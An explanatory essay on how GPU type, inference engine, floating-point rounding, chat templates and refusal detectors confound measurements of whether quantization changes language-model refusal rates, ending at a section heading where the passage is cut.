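# Hardware and inference-engine differences as a confound in measuring the safety of quantized language models

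## Why the same weights can give different answers on different machines

A large language model consists of a file of several billion numbers, called weights, and a program that multiplies them by numbers derived from a prompt. Quantization shrinks the file by storing each weight in fewer than the usual 16 bits, most often 8 or 4. A 4-bit copy is about a quarter of the original's size, small enough for a laptop or a phone. Third parties, rather than the developer, often make these copies. Kaya (2026) points out in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* that this takes a single command. Users assume without checking that the copy still refuses the same requests.

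Researchers have started to check whether quantization affects a model's safety, usually by sending the same harmful requests to the original and quantized versions, counting the refusals, and treating any difference as an effect of quantization. But the two runs may also use different graphics processors (GPUs), software or settings. Because of how computers round numbers, each of these can change a model's replies even when the weights are identical.

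### Rounding and the order of addition

Computers store fractional numbers in floating-point form, a binary version of scientific notation with a sign, an exponent that sets the scale, and a mantissa that holds the significant digits. Language models mostly use three such formats: FP32, which has 32 bits, and FP16 and BF16, which have 16 each. BF16 uses more of its bits for the exponent than FP16 does, which gives it the same range as FP32 but leaves a very short mantissa. In each format, the gap between neighbouring values doubles at every power of two, so large numbers are stored more coarsely than small ones.

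| Format | Exponent bits | Mantissa bits | Gap between 16 and 32 | Gap between 256 and 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 8 | 23 | 0.0000019 | 0.000031 |
| FP16 | 5 | 10 | 0.016 | 0.25 |
| BF16 | 8 | 7 | 0.125 | 2 |

Floating-point addition is not associative, which means that the grouping of a sum can change the result, because each addition is rounded to a value the format can represent. In BF16, the next value after 256 is 258. The sum 256 + 1 falls exactly halfway between them, and the standard rule for ties (take the neighbour whose last mantissa bit is zero) rounds it to 256. Adding another 1 gives 256 again, so (256 + 1) + 1 = 256. Adding the two ones first gives 2, which BF16 can represent, so 256 + (1 + 1) = 258.

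Adding ordinary decimals in a different order can also change the total. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, add 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1.0. In BF16, the total is about 1.008 if the two small numbers are added first and exactly 1 if 0.0027 is added last, while FP32 gives the same total both ways. FP32 is less sensitive to order, but order still changes the last bits of the total when adding 0.1, −0.1 and 0.2. In a demonstration from Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, ten thousand shuffles of the same eight numbers produced 102 different sums.

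A language model adds thousands of products to compute each intermediate number. Software often keeps the running total in FP32 and rounds to BF16 only at the end, which makes discrepancies between machines smaller and rarer. They can still occur because a total close to the midpoint between two BF16 values can round up on one machine and down on another.

### Engines, kernels, builds and batches

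An inference engine is the software that loads a model and generates text. vLLM and SGLang are common on servers, while llama.cpp and Ollama are common on personal machines. The engine passes each operation, such as a matrix multiplication, to a kernel, which is a routine written for a particular kind of processor. The kernel fixes the reduction order, which is the order in which partial results are added to the total. To add 100 numbers, for example, one GPU core can add them all, or five cores can add 20 each and a final step can add the five subtotals. Both methods are correct, but they round at different points, so their totals can differ. The faster method depends on the chip and the size of the job, so kernels for different GPUs, or from different releases of the same library, may use different reduction orders.

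Engines also change from week to week. A build is an engine compiled from one commit (a saved state of its source code) with a given compiler, flags and libraries. Two builds that share a name may contain different kernels. The preprint *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison* (Blagojevich and Sunderland, 2026) identifies its copy of llama.cpp as b11671, commit ba3c05f7, which is about as much detail as another laboratory would need. The stack is everything that runs the model: the engine and its build, the libraries, the driver, the hardware and the runtime settings.

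Engines save time by processing several requests together in a batch. An engine is batch-invariant if a request's result does not depend on the number or content of the other requests in its batch. Engines usually lack this property because their kernels split sums differently for small and large batches, as SGLang's developers explain in LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025).

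Sources disagree about whether the order of operations varies at random. Yuan and colleagues attribute the variation to thread scheduling, meaning which of the GPU's parallel threads happens to run first. Thinking Machines Lab quotes that explanation and rejects it as the main cause. It multiplied the same two BF16 matrices a thousand times on a GPU and got bit-identical results every time. Its post also notes that the computation from prompt to next token typically contains no operation whose order depends on which thread finishes first. The test supports the lab's account, in which the kernel and the shape of the batch determine the order in advance.

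Two machines can give different results even when each repeats its own results exactly. A safety test that gives the same refusal rate in three runs on one computer may therefore give a different rate on another.

### From a rounding error to a refusal

A model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step it computes a score, called a logit, for every token in a vocabulary of tens or hundreds of thousands. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities. For logits z₁, z₂ and so on, the probability of token i is

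pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

In *The Token Not Taken*, Hydari and Iqbal (2026) give an example with a vocabulary of four tokens. The tokens' logits of 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0 become probabilities of 63.7, 20.2, 14.2 and 1.9 percent. Greedy decoding, also known as temperature 0, always picks the most probable token, here the first. Many evaluators choose it when they want a repeatable test because it involves no random draw. The chosen token is added to the text, and the model then scores the candidates for the next one.

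A rounding error doesn't change which token ranks first when the lead is 63.7 to 20.2, but it can when two tokens are nearly tied. Suppose a model is answering a borderline request, and its top two candidates for the first token are "I", which would begin "I cannot help with that", and "Sure", with logits of 20.05 and 20.02 before rounding. BF16 values between 16 and 32 are 0.125 apart, so both logits round to 20.0 and the tokens tie. Software typically breaks the tie by choosing the token with the lower number in the vocabulary, a rule unrelated to safety. If the same weights run through a kernel with a different reduction order, the accumulated difference might raise the logit for "Sure" by 0.05, to 20.07. This is just past the midpoint between 20.0 and 20.125, so it rounds up to 20.125 and "Sure" ranks first.

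Yuan and colleagues observed such a case on a mathematics or coding benchmark rather than a safety test. Two BF16 runs of one model on the same question produced identical output up to a certain token. At that token, the probabilities in the first run were 49.75 percent for "know" and 43.91 percent for "have". In the second run, they were 46.65 percent for "have" and 46.64 percent for "know". The ratio of the first pair is 1.133, which corresponds to a logit gap of 0.125 (e^0.125 ≈ 1.133), the width of a single BF16 step.

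Once the tokens differ, every later score is computed from a different text. Two versions of an answer to a maths problem may well still reach the same result, but a refusal depends much more on how it starts. A reply that opens with "I cannot" mostly goes on to explain why, while one that opens with "Sure" mostly goes on to help. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) compared the output probabilities of safety-trained Llama and Gemma models with those of their counterparts without that training. It found the largest differences in the first few tokens, where phrases such as "I cannot" and "I apologize" appear. Even a model without safety training looks safe when it is given a refusal phrase to continue.

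The first word may matter less in reasoning models, which write a long passage of working before they answer. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026) reports that a simple linear classifier, reading the model's internal state at the first token of that passage, predicted the eventual refusal or compliance with a balanced accuracy of 0.76 to 0.88. A classifier that saw only the token did little better than chance. These models may therefore already lean towards refusing or complying before they write anything. Most requests are also not borderline. If a model gives refusal a 99 percent probability, no plausible rounding difference will change the outcome.

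### What quantization changes

Quantization is also a form of rounding, but it is deliberate and much coarser. Four bits can represent only sixteen values, so quantization formats reduce the rounding error by dividing the weights into small groups and giving each group its own scale. The default 4-bit versions in Kaya's study use groups of 64, and the scales and offsets bring the total storage to 4.5 bits per weight.

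Some quantization methods round only the weights and leave the activations, the intermediate numbers the model computes from the prompt, in 16 bits. Others round both, so the processor can multiply 8-bit numbers together, which makes the model faster as well as smaller. W4A16 means 4-bit weights with 16-bit activations, and W8A8 means 8 bits for each. Whoever makes the file rounds the weights once, but the engine rounds the activations on every run, and the result depends on the prompt and, with some methods, on the batch.

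The names that recur in this literature refer to different sorts of thing, some to files, some to procedures and some to number types:

- GGUF is the file format of llama.cpp and Ollama, with types such as Q8_0 (about 8.5 bits per weight) and Q4_K_M (about 5).
- GPTQ is a procedure that rounds a layer's weights in sequence and adjusts those still to come so that they offset the error made so far.
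- AWQ is a procedure that, before rounding, scales up the weights that multiply the largest activations, so that these weights lose less.
- INT8 is an 8-bit integer: at most 256 evenly spaced levels, multiplied by a scale.
- FP8 is an 8-bit floating-point number, with levels that crowd together near zero and spread out farther away.

### How safety is scored

A safety test sends a model harmful requests or jailbreaks (prompts written to get around its refusals) and labels each reply. The refusal rate is the share of requests the model declines, and the attack success rate is the share it complies with. The two would add up to 100 percent if every reply were clearly one or the other, but some replies are gibberish. In *Investigating the Impact of Quantization Methods on the Safety and Reliability*, Kharinaev, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2025) had five linguists rate answers from Llama 3.1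 8B, with a separate category for errors. That category held 0.7 percent of the original model's answers and 6.3 percent of those from one 2-bit version. A test that counts every non-refusal as a successful attack would count those broken replies as harmful.

Few teams can afford linguists, and the cheapest substitute is a keyword detector. The one in *SafeSteer* (2026) marks a reply as a refusal if it contains any of eighteen phrases, among them "I'm sorry", "As an AI" and the bare word "illegal", so a reply that gives full instructions and then mentions that they are illegal counts as a refusal. *SafeSteer* also uses a second language model as a judge, which receives the request, the reply and a written definition of refusal, and returns a verdict. Under that definition, a lecture on ethics with no usable answer counts as a refusal whatever words it contains.

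*Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models* (Abbas, Zia and Windridge, 2026) compared automated refusal detection with human labels on 100 replies from models with fewer than two billion parameters. On harmful requests, a typical keyword detector, which searched the first 200 characters for 30 phrases, caught a third of the refusals. It missed some because one model family used curly apostrophes, which the phrase list did not contain, and others because the refusal began after the first 200 characters. The sample deliberately included 20 replies with these two problems; without them, the detector caught 60 percent. A repaired version caught 80 percent, and WildGuard, a classifier with seven billion parameters, caught 95 percent. The human labels were themselves uncertain, since the two annotators agreed only moderately before they settled their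 differences. Model judges can also miss many harmful replies. Kaya, who did the human labelling himself, counted 38 percent of one model's replies as harmful, while his judge counted 21 percent. Much of the gap came from replies that a length limit had cut off just as they began to comply.

An inaccurate instrument does not necessarily spoil a comparison, and Abbas and colleagues show with a short formula when it does. Let π be the true refusal rate, s the share of refusals that the detector catches, and c the share of other replies that it correctly passes over. The measured rate is then

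m = sπ + (1 − c)(1 − π)

If s and c are the same for the original and the quantized version, detector error can shrink the measured difference between them but cannot create one. If quantization changes how the model phrases its refusals, however, s changes too. For example, if both versions refuse 60 percent of requests, and the detector catches 80 percent of the original's refusals and 70 percent of the quantized version's, with no false alarms, the measured rates are 48 and 42 percent, a six-point drop even though the true rate is unchanged. A milder version of this seems to have occurred in the paper's own data. At 4 bits, refusals fell by 4.7 points as measured by the repaired detector, while harmful compliance rose by 2.6 points according to the estimate calibrated on human labels.

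Even with a perfect detector, an overall rate can hide flips, which are prompts whose labels differ between two conditions, because flips in opposite directions cancel. The measure comes from work on accuracy by Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024). In *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, they tested six quantization schemes on standard question sets and found that accuracy stayed within two points of the original while up to 13.6 percent of the answers switched between right and wrong. They traced the switches to questions on which the model's best and second-best options had nearly equal probabilities. The gap between those probabilities tends to be smaller for wrong answers, so wrong answers change more often than right ones, which keeps the number of switches in each direction roughly equal.

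Refusals behave similarly. Kaya compared three chat models of three to four billion parameters with their 8-bit versions on 562 harmful requests, with the first eight tokens of a compliant reply already filled in. The judge's label changed on 9.6, 10.1 and 3.0 percent of the requests, while the rate of harmful replies changed by +0.7, −1.2 and −1.2 points, all indistinguishable from zero. Kaya attributes the label changes to the process described above, in which a small perturbation changes an early token and the rest of the reply follows it toward complying or refusing. The prefilled opening leaves many replies close to the line between the two, so labels probably changed more often in this test than they would in ordinary use.

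Some authors count flips in one direction only. *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026), which studies compression of the memory an engine keeps of earlier tokens, mainly measures the share of the original model's refusals that turn into compliance. Prompts that the model never refused cannot dilute that figure. But a disturbance that flips equal numbers of prompts each way still produces a positive score, even though it leaves the refusal rate unchanged.

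### One difference, two causes

Consider a study that runs a 16-bit original in vLLM on a data-centre GPU and its Q4_K_M version in llama.cpp on a workstation, and finds that the second refuses less often. Call the stacks A and B, and write R for the refusal rate. The study has measured

R(quantized, B) − R(original, A) = [R(quantized, B) − R(original, B)] + [R(original, B) − R(original, A)]

If the original model is run on stack A and the quantized model on stack B, the difference between their safety scores is the sum of two effects. One is the effect of quantization on stack B, and the other is the effect of moving the unchanged original from stack A to stack B. Separating them requires at least a run of the original on stack B, however many prompts are added to the first two runs. The two effects can also have opposite signs, in which case a real loss of safety may show up as no change.

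Differences in inference software can also change a model's answers. Blagojevich and Sunderland list the engine, the server process, the batching and the kernel as sources of variation. One library selected its kernel based only on which packages would load, without notifying the user. The chat template, which is the markup an engine adds around the user's message, can also differ. To measure the size of these effects, they gave two models the same 2,400 decisions, such as picking a customer's intent from a list. Changing only the engine, at 16 bits, changed between 6 and 16 decisions. Within llama.cpp, going from 16 bits to the 8-bit format Q8_0 changed 21 decisions for one model and 25 for the other, while going to the 4-bit format Q4_K_M changed 139 and 84. On these figures, the effect of changing engines is too small to be mistaken for a 4-bit effect, but it could account for a good part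 of an apparent 8-bit effect. However, the models in this test make one choice per question, while a chat model makes one at every token, and each choice is another chance for a near-tie to be resolved differently.

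## One model on different GPUs: how far greedy outputs diverge

In a June 2025 preprint, published at NeurIPS later that year as *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, Yuan and colleagues measured how much a model's answers vary with the GPUs that run it. They tested two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B (R1-Qwen and R1-Llama below), and two chat models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The tasks were AIME'24 (30 competition mathematics problems), MATH500 (500 easier ones) and the easy, medium and hard parts of LiveCodeBench (programming problems). The reasoning models could write up to 32,768 tokens per answer and the chat models up to 2,048.

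Every run used vLLM and greedy decoding. The twelve configurations combined two GPU types (L40S and A100), two GPU counts (two and four) and three batch sizes (8, 16 and 32 requests). Each configuration ran in BF16, FP16 and FP32. None of the models was quantized, so the results show how hardware and inference settings affect the original models.

The table gives the spread across the twelve configurations, in the order BF16 / FP16 / FP32. SD stands for standard deviation.

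| Measure | R1-Qwen | R1-Llama | Qwen2.5 | Llama-3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME'24 accuracy, SD in points | 9.2 / 5.7 / 0 | 4.6 / 6.0 / 0 | 1.7 / 0 / 0 | 1.9 / 1.3 / 0 |
| AIME'24 answer length, mean SD in tokens | 9,190 / 5,990 / 0 | 9,349 / 7,822 / 0 | 211 / 48 / 0 | 119 / 50 / 0 |
| MATH500 accuracy, SD in points | 1.0 / 1.1 / 0.1 | 1.6 / 0.7 / 0.2 | 0.8 / 0.4 / 0 | 0.9 / 0.3 / 0.1 |
| MATH500 problems with differing text, % | 99.6 / 86.0 / 5.8 | 100 / 87.8 / 6.0 | 90.2 / 37.6 / 1.8 | 77.6 / 36.0 / 9.2 |
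| MATH500, mean token where texts split | 65 / 395 / 1,826 | 77 / 463 / 1,855 | 104 / 268 / – | 38 / 285 / 1,510 |

The paper's abstract reports variation of up to 9 percent in accuracy and 9,000 tokens in length for R1-Qwen. These figures match the standard deviations in the first two rows, so the gaps between the best and worst runs are larger. On A100s alone, R1-Qwen in BF16 solved between 11 and 16 of the 30 AIME problems, depending on the number of GPUs and the batch size, while in FP32 it solved 13 every time. The percentage of heads in 30 tosses of a fair coin also has a standard deviation of about 9 points.

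Accuracy was steadier on MATH500, with a standard deviation of only one point, even though almost every R1-Qwen answer changed its wording somewhere. Presumably some of the changed answers reached the same result, and among the rest, gains and losses in accuracy cancelled out. A refusal rate should likewise be steadier over several hundred prompts than over thirty.

In FP16, which has a longer mantissa than BF16, the outputs diverged after several hundred tokens rather than within the first hundred or so. Accuracy was not always more stable, since R1-Llama's accuracy on AIME varied more in FP16 than in BF16. FP32 removed nearly all the variation, but the paper gives inconsistent figures for what remained. The share of differing R1-Qwen answers on MATH500 is 2.2 percent in the text but 5.8 percent in the table, and for Qwen2.5 one table shows no divergence where another shows 1.8 percent.

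Yuan and colleagues give two reasons why reasoning models vary more. Their top two candidate tokens are often nearly tied, and their answers are long, so an early change can alter the reasoning over thousands of later tokens. The AIME figures probably exaggerate the difference between reasoning and chat models. The two chat models solved only about 11 and 4 percent of the AIME problems when the team used random sampling instead of greedy decoding, so they had few correct answers to lose.

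Averaging over randomly sampled answers also reduced the variation between configurations, but did not eliminate it. Across the six A100 configurations, R1-Qwen's greedy BF16 accuracy on AIME had a standard deviation of 5.4 points. With 16 sampled answers per problem, the standard deviation of the average accuracy was 1.7 points, and with 64 it was 0.4. The paper therefore recommends either many sampled runs with error bars or a single greedy run in FP32.

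### Changing only the GPU

The twelve configurations differ in GPU count and batch size as well as GPU type. Where the paper separates the two GPU types, it reports how much accuracy varies within each type but not the difference between them. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (Cooper, Jeong and colleagues, 2026), a preprint, isolates the effect of the GPU by comparing an A100, an L40S and an H100, one GPU at a time, with identical software and a batch size of 32. The models were R1-Llama, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B, again unquantized.

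In BF16, the output text differed between at least one pair of GPUs on 31 to 100 percent of problems, depending on the model and task. Repeating a run on the same GPU with another random seed changed at most 25 percent of the texts. Greedy decoding does not use the seed, and the preprint attributes those changes to differences in which requests shared a batch.

The preprint also explains the rates. Let g be the gap between the logits of the two leading tokens, and Δ the amount by which that gap differs between two GPUs. The token can flip only if |Δ| exceeds g and the shift favours the second token, which happens about half the time. The chance of a flip at one token, and the chance that a text of L tokens contains at least one, are then roughly

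p = ½ · P(g < |Δ|)  and  1 − (1 − p)^L

In BF16 the median shift was 0.063. For small x, the share of positions with a gap below x was between 0.06x and 0.17x. If we take 0.1x as a round figure, the chance of a split at each token, p, is about 0.003. The chance of a split is then 6 percent within 20 tokens, 47 percent within 200 and 99.8 percent within 2,000. Across the settings in which texts differed, the full calculation typically predicted about 1.5 times as much divergence as Cooper and colleagues measured, which is close enough to support the mechanism.

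This arithmetic suggests that most outputs diverge after an ordinary chat model has begun to refuse or comply. But it applies to an average position in an answer to a maths or science question. In a reply to a borderline request, the two most likely first tokens may be much closer in probability.

The chat template of Llama 3.2 writes the current date into the prompt, so runs on different days use different prompts. In tests by Cooper and colleagues, this alone made outputs appear to differ between GPUs on up to 37.6 percent of problems, when they would otherwise have matched. They fixed the date for all reported results. A study that runs the original model and the quantized version on different days is affected in the same way, even on one machine.

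### LayerCast and its cost

Yuan and colleagues estimate that running a model entirely in FP32 takes twice the memory and time of BF16. Their remedy, LayerCast, loads the model in FP32 and rounds the weights of the linear layers, which hold most of the parameters, to BF16 for storage. During inference it converts the weight matrices back to FP32 one at a time, just before each multiplication, so the arithmetic is still done in FP32. With LayerCast, R1-Qwen solved 13 of the 30 AIME problems in all six A100 configurations. Fewer than 3.4 percent of its texts differed, and memory use was 34 percent below full FP32.

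The paper gives no timings for LayerCast. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a web summary of the work, say it provides most of the reproducibility of FP32 "at a small fraction of the cost". That may hold for memory, but it doesn't hold for speed in the measurements that Zhu, Thai and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Numerical Instability in LLM Inference*, made on Qwen3-14B:

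| GPU | BF16, ms per token | LayerCast in FP32, ms per token | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA A100 | 108 | 1,332 | 12.3 times |
| NVIDIA H100 | 42 | 547 | 13.1 times |
| AMD MI300X | 55 | 243 | 4.4 times |

Part of the slowdown comes from memory traffic, because the GPU has to read the weights to produce each token, and LayerCast makes it read an FP32 copy twice the size of the stored one. FP32 arithmetic also bypasses the units that make these chips fast. According to Zhu and colleagues, an H100 multiplies BF16 matrices almost 15 times as fast as FP32 ones. The slowdown is probably acceptable for a safety test of a few hundred prompts with short replies, but not for a public service.

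Evaluators also need to check that computations set to FP32 actually run in FP32. Recent NVIDIA GPUs often do nominal FP32 multiplications in TF32, a format that keeps only ten mantissa bits, as many as FP16. Zhu and colleagues asked five models medical, legal and financial questions and compared the answers with those from an FP32 run on an H100. BF16 changed 8 to 17 percent of the answers, LayerCast with TF32 changed 2 to 4 percent, and LayerCast with true FP32 changed at most 0.01 percent.

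Even in true FP32, the reduction order depends on each GPU's kernels, so the logits still differ slightly. In the three-GPU comparison by Cooper and colleagues, texts generated with LayerCast differed on up to 0.51 percent of problems. The kernels that Cooper and colleagues wrote fix the order and give bit-identical results for the linear layers. An FP32 refusal rate gives laboratories a common reference, but most users run the model in 16 bits or fewer, so a borderline prompt that is refused in FP32 may be answered on a user's machine, or the reverse.

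### A safety score taken before any text

Some safety measures don't depend on generated text. *From Latent Space to Jacobian Space* (Mosafer, 2026), a single-author preprint, scores a model on its activations at the last token of the prompt, before the model generates anything. For each layer, Mosafer fits a linear map that converts the activations into a ranking of vocabulary words, an estimate of what the model is about to output. A prompt's score rises with each word from a fixed safety list that appears among the top 100. The final figure, SafetyAUC, is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is chance. Because fitting the maps involves random draws, the result varies with the seed.

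The results for the four smallest chat models were as follows. NF4 is a 4-bit format for the weights; the arithmetic stayed in FP32.

| Model | CPU, FP32 (± SD over seeds) | GPU, FP32 | GPU, FP16 | GPU, NF4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2-135M | 0.581 ± 0.109 | 0.544 | 0.497 | 0.665 |
| SmolLM2-360M | 0.467 ± 0.038 | 0.373 | 0.454 | 0.451 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.564 ± 0.032 | 0.558 | 0.543 | 0.430 |
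| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.790 ± 0.018 | 0.777 | 0.796 | 0.740 |

At 1.5 billion parameters, the score was 0.790 on the CPU, 0.777 on the GPU and 0.796 in FP16, differences no larger than those between seeds. NF4 lowered it to 0.740, which is 0.037 below the FP32 run on the same GPU. At 0.5 billion, NF4 lowered the score from slightly above chance to below it. At 135 million, NF4 raised the score to 0.665. Mosafer counts this among the shifts that exceed seed variation, although 0.665 is within one standard deviation of the CPU average. The evidence that 4-bit weights change the score is therefore stronger for the two Qwen models than for the smallest model.

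The comparison between devices also has weaknesses. The CPU and GPU columns use different seeds, so they mix device effects with seed effects, and the 360-million-parameter model did fall by 0.094 on the GPU. These GPU runs all used a Tesla P100, so they don't test whether results change between GPUs. In the FP16 runs, Mosafer still fitted the maps in FP32.

Such a score should move less than generated text. The model processes each prompt once and chooses no tokens, so a rounding error cannot change an early word and, through it, the rest of the reply. Small errors also have little effect on the sum. A listed word adds 1 to a prompt's score in first place and 0.15 in hundredth place, so a word that slips just out of the top 100 lowers the score only slightly. The last step compares 313 harmful prompts with 250 harmless ones, in 78,250 pairs. The result changes only when two prompts in a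 pair swap order, and swaps in opposite directions cancel.

A greedy choice, by contrast, either stays the same or changes completely. Zhu and colleagues found that answers to medical questions seldom flipped until the error in the model's final activations passed a threshold, then flipped much more often. This fits the explanation, but testing it would require measuring both the activation score and the replies in the same runs. Until someone does that, a stable activation score is poor evidence that refusals are stable too.

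### GPU type, quantization and refusals together

A limited search found no experiment that varies both the GPU type and the quantization format and counts refusals. The closest is a comparison of formats by Abbas and colleagues, which includes refusals of 250 harmless prompts. Averaged over their models, the refusal rate was 18.6 percent at 16 bits, 19.6 at 8 bits and 19.1 at 4 bits. Some individual models changed much more at 4 bits. For example, the rate rose by 22.4 points for Qwen2.5-0.5B and fell by 15.2 points for Qwen2.5-1.5B. At 8 bits, no model changed by more than 3.6 points, and none of the changes was statistically significant.

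Changing the hardware shifts MATH500 accuracy by a point or two. If it shifts refusal rates by about as much, which is a guess, it could account for much of a 3.6-point change but cannot explain changes of 15 or 22 points.

The effect of the GPU may also depend on the quantization format. Cooper and colleagues note that kernels for 4-bit weights usually tune themselves to the device they run on, so quantized versions have no protection against differences between GPUs. Zhu and colleagues argue that formats that round the activations make results less reproducible, while weight-only formats do not. If they are right, a W8A8 version should vary more across GPUs than a W4A16 version of the same model, even though it stores its weights more precisely.

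## A 4-bit model that scored safer than its 16-bit original

*Technical Report 136* (March 2026) from Banterhearts, a research project that tests language models on consumer hardware, includes a comparison in which the inference engine changed along with the precision. The report is unreviewed and based on one run per configuration.

The project tested Llama 3.2 1B, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen 2.5 1.5B on a laptop GPU. Ollama ran the Q4_K_M and Q8_0 versions. vLLM and Hugging Face's Text Generation Inference (TGI) ran the originals in FP16. All runs used greedy decoding and capped replies at 256 tokens.

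Each configuration received 468 safety prompts: 100 harmful requests from AdvBench, 120 jailbreak prompts, 198 questions about social bias and 50 about common misconceptions. A keyword detector with about 15 phrases labelled the refusals. The safety score is the average over all 468 prompts. As a control, the models also answered 400 multiple-choice questions on general knowledge and science.

| Model | Measure | Ollama, Q4_K_M | Ollama, Q8_0 | vLLM, FP16 | TGI, FP16 |
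|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | Safety score | 0.858 | 0.876 | 0.628 | 0.625 |
| | Jailbreak refusals, % | 92.5 | 98.3 | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| | AdvBench refusals, % | 88 | 95 | 54 | 54 |
| | Control questions correct, % | 32.3 | 36.3 | 34.5 | 35.5 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Safety score | 0.803 | 0.809 | 0.748 | 0.744 |
| | Jailbreak refusals, % | 89.2 | 94.2 | 58.3 | 57.5 |
| | AdvBench refusals, % | 54 | 49 | 69 | 69 |
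| | Control questions correct, % | 64.8 | 66.0 | 58.3 | 58.3 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | Safety score | 0.818 | 0.848 | 0.792 | 0.782 |
| | Jailbreak refusals, % | 63.3 | 71.7 | 57.5 | 45.8 |
| | AdvBench refusals, % | 98 | 99 | 98 | 98 |
| | Control questions correct, % | 60.3 | 64.8 | 65.5 | 65.5 |

Llama 3.2 1B scored 23 points higher at 4 bits than at 16. For the other two models, the gaps between Ollama and the 16-bit engines averaged about 6 and 5 points. Only one of the eight comparisons between Ollama and a 16-bit engine for these two models stayed significant after correction for multiple tests. Llama 3.2 3B even refused fewer AdvBench requests on Ollama than on the other engines.

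Banterhearts concludes from the control questions that changing the engine affects the 1B model's safety rather than its general ability. But this model answered only about a third of the questions correctly, and guessing among four options would get a quarter right, so its score had little room to fall. The more capable Llama 3.2 3B's control score varied by 7.8 points across the four configurations, compared with 6.5 points for its safety score.

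The 4-bit versions look safer only in comparison with originals that ran in a different engine, so these results don't show that quantization makes a model safer. Within Ollama, where only the precision changed, the 4-bit version scored slightly lower than the 8-bit version for all three models, by 1.8, 0.5 and 3.0 points, but none of these differences was statistically significant.

### The two missing runs

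The Ollama and vLLM runs differed in engine, file format, chat template and precision. The weights also came from different sources. Ollama downloaded the Llama models from its own library, while the 16-bit engines used copies that the company Unsloth had republished on Hugging Face.

A two-by-two design separates quantization from the rest. It runs the original and the quantized version on both stacks, which gives four refusal rates:

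| | vLLM stack | Ollama stack |
|---|---|---|
| Original | μ | μ + β |
| Quantized version | μ + α | μ + α + β + γ |

Here μ is the original's rate on vLLM, α is the effect of quantization on vLLM, and β is the effect of moving the original to Ollama. The last term, γ, allows quantization to have a different effect on Ollama than on vLLM. A study that runs only the diagonal, from top left to bottom right, measures

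(μ + α + β + γ) − μ = α + β + γ

For Llama 3.2 1B at 8 bits, the safety score rose by 24.8 points along this diagonal. If γ is zero, the whole rise could come from the stack, or quantization could have lowered the score by 10 points while the stack raised it by 34.8. A third run separates the two effects on one stack, and a fourth shows whether quantization has the same effect on the other stack.

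The two untested combinations are the original model on Ollama and the quantized model on vLLM. Banterhearts says that testing them would require loading Hugging Face weights in Ollama, which Ollama does not support, or GGUF weights in vLLM, which is not standard. But Ollama offers 16-bit GGUF versions, and Banterhearts itself gives the suffix that selects them. To test the quantized model on vLLM, an evaluator could expand the Q4_K_M weights back to 16 bits, which preserves their rounding errors, and load the result. An AWQ or GPTQ file would not be a valid substitute because it rounds the weights differently.

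The project had in fact already run the original on Ollama. Banterhearts' *Technical Report 134 v3* (2026), published in April and also unreviewed, gives refusal rates for 16-bit GGUF versions of the same three models. The rates cover the 220 AdvBench and jailbreak prompts together. Combining the two reports fills three of the four cells:

| Model | Original, vLLM | Original, Ollama | Q4_K_M, Ollama | Effect of stack | Effect of 4 bits on Ollama |
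|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 51.8% | 93.6% | 90.5% | +41.8 | −3.2 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 63.2% | 76.4% | 66.4% | +13.2 | −10.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 75.9% | 84.1% | 80.0% | +8.2 | −4.1 |

For every model, moving to Ollama raised the measured refusal rate and quantizing to 4 bits lowered it. The increase from Ollama was larger, so the 4-bit model on Ollama looks safer than the 16-bit model on the original engine.

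The vLLM and Ollama figures come from separate runs, which matters more for the small effects than for the large one. Both reports include Q4_K_M runs of the Llama models on Ollama, made three days apart. The 1B model refused 90.5 percent of the prompts both times, but the 3B model's refusal rate rose from 66.4 to 73.2 percent. The 3B model's 10-point loss at 4 bits is therefore not much larger than the 6.8-point difference between two runs of the same configuration. Variation of that size is far too small to explain the 42-point stack effect on the 1B model.

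### Chat templates and other candidates

Banterhearts attributes the stack effect to chat templates. A GGUF file contains its own template, while vLLM and TGI read one from the tokenizer settings published with the original model, and the two templates may format the same request differently. The abstract of the March report presents this as the mechanism, but a later table more fairly rates it "supported but not proven".

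The best evidence for this confound is the text of the replies. Banterhearts measured overlap by dividing the number of distinct tokens two replies share by the number that appear in either. The average was 0.67 between the two quantized versions on Ollama and 0.74 between vLLM and TGI, but only 0.20 to 0.28 between Ollama and either vLLM or TGI. Going from 8 bits to 4 changed the text much less than changing the stack did, so something other than weight precision must have differed.

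A different template would have this effect, but a different tokenizer or sampling setting could too. The March report lists the temperature, seed and length limit for its runs, but no repetition penalty, a setting that lowers the scores of tokens already in the text. Ollama applies one by default, and nothing in the report confirms that Banterhearts switched it off. Ollama was version 0.6.2, but the vLLM and TGI versions are unknown because their containers carry only the tag "latest", which moves to each new release.

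To test this directly, an evaluator could print the exact tokens each engine passes to the model, then send one fixed token sequence to both engines with all penalties off. If the gap closed, the evaluator could restore the two templates and then the penalty, one at a time, to find the cause.

### The judge saw a much smaller gap

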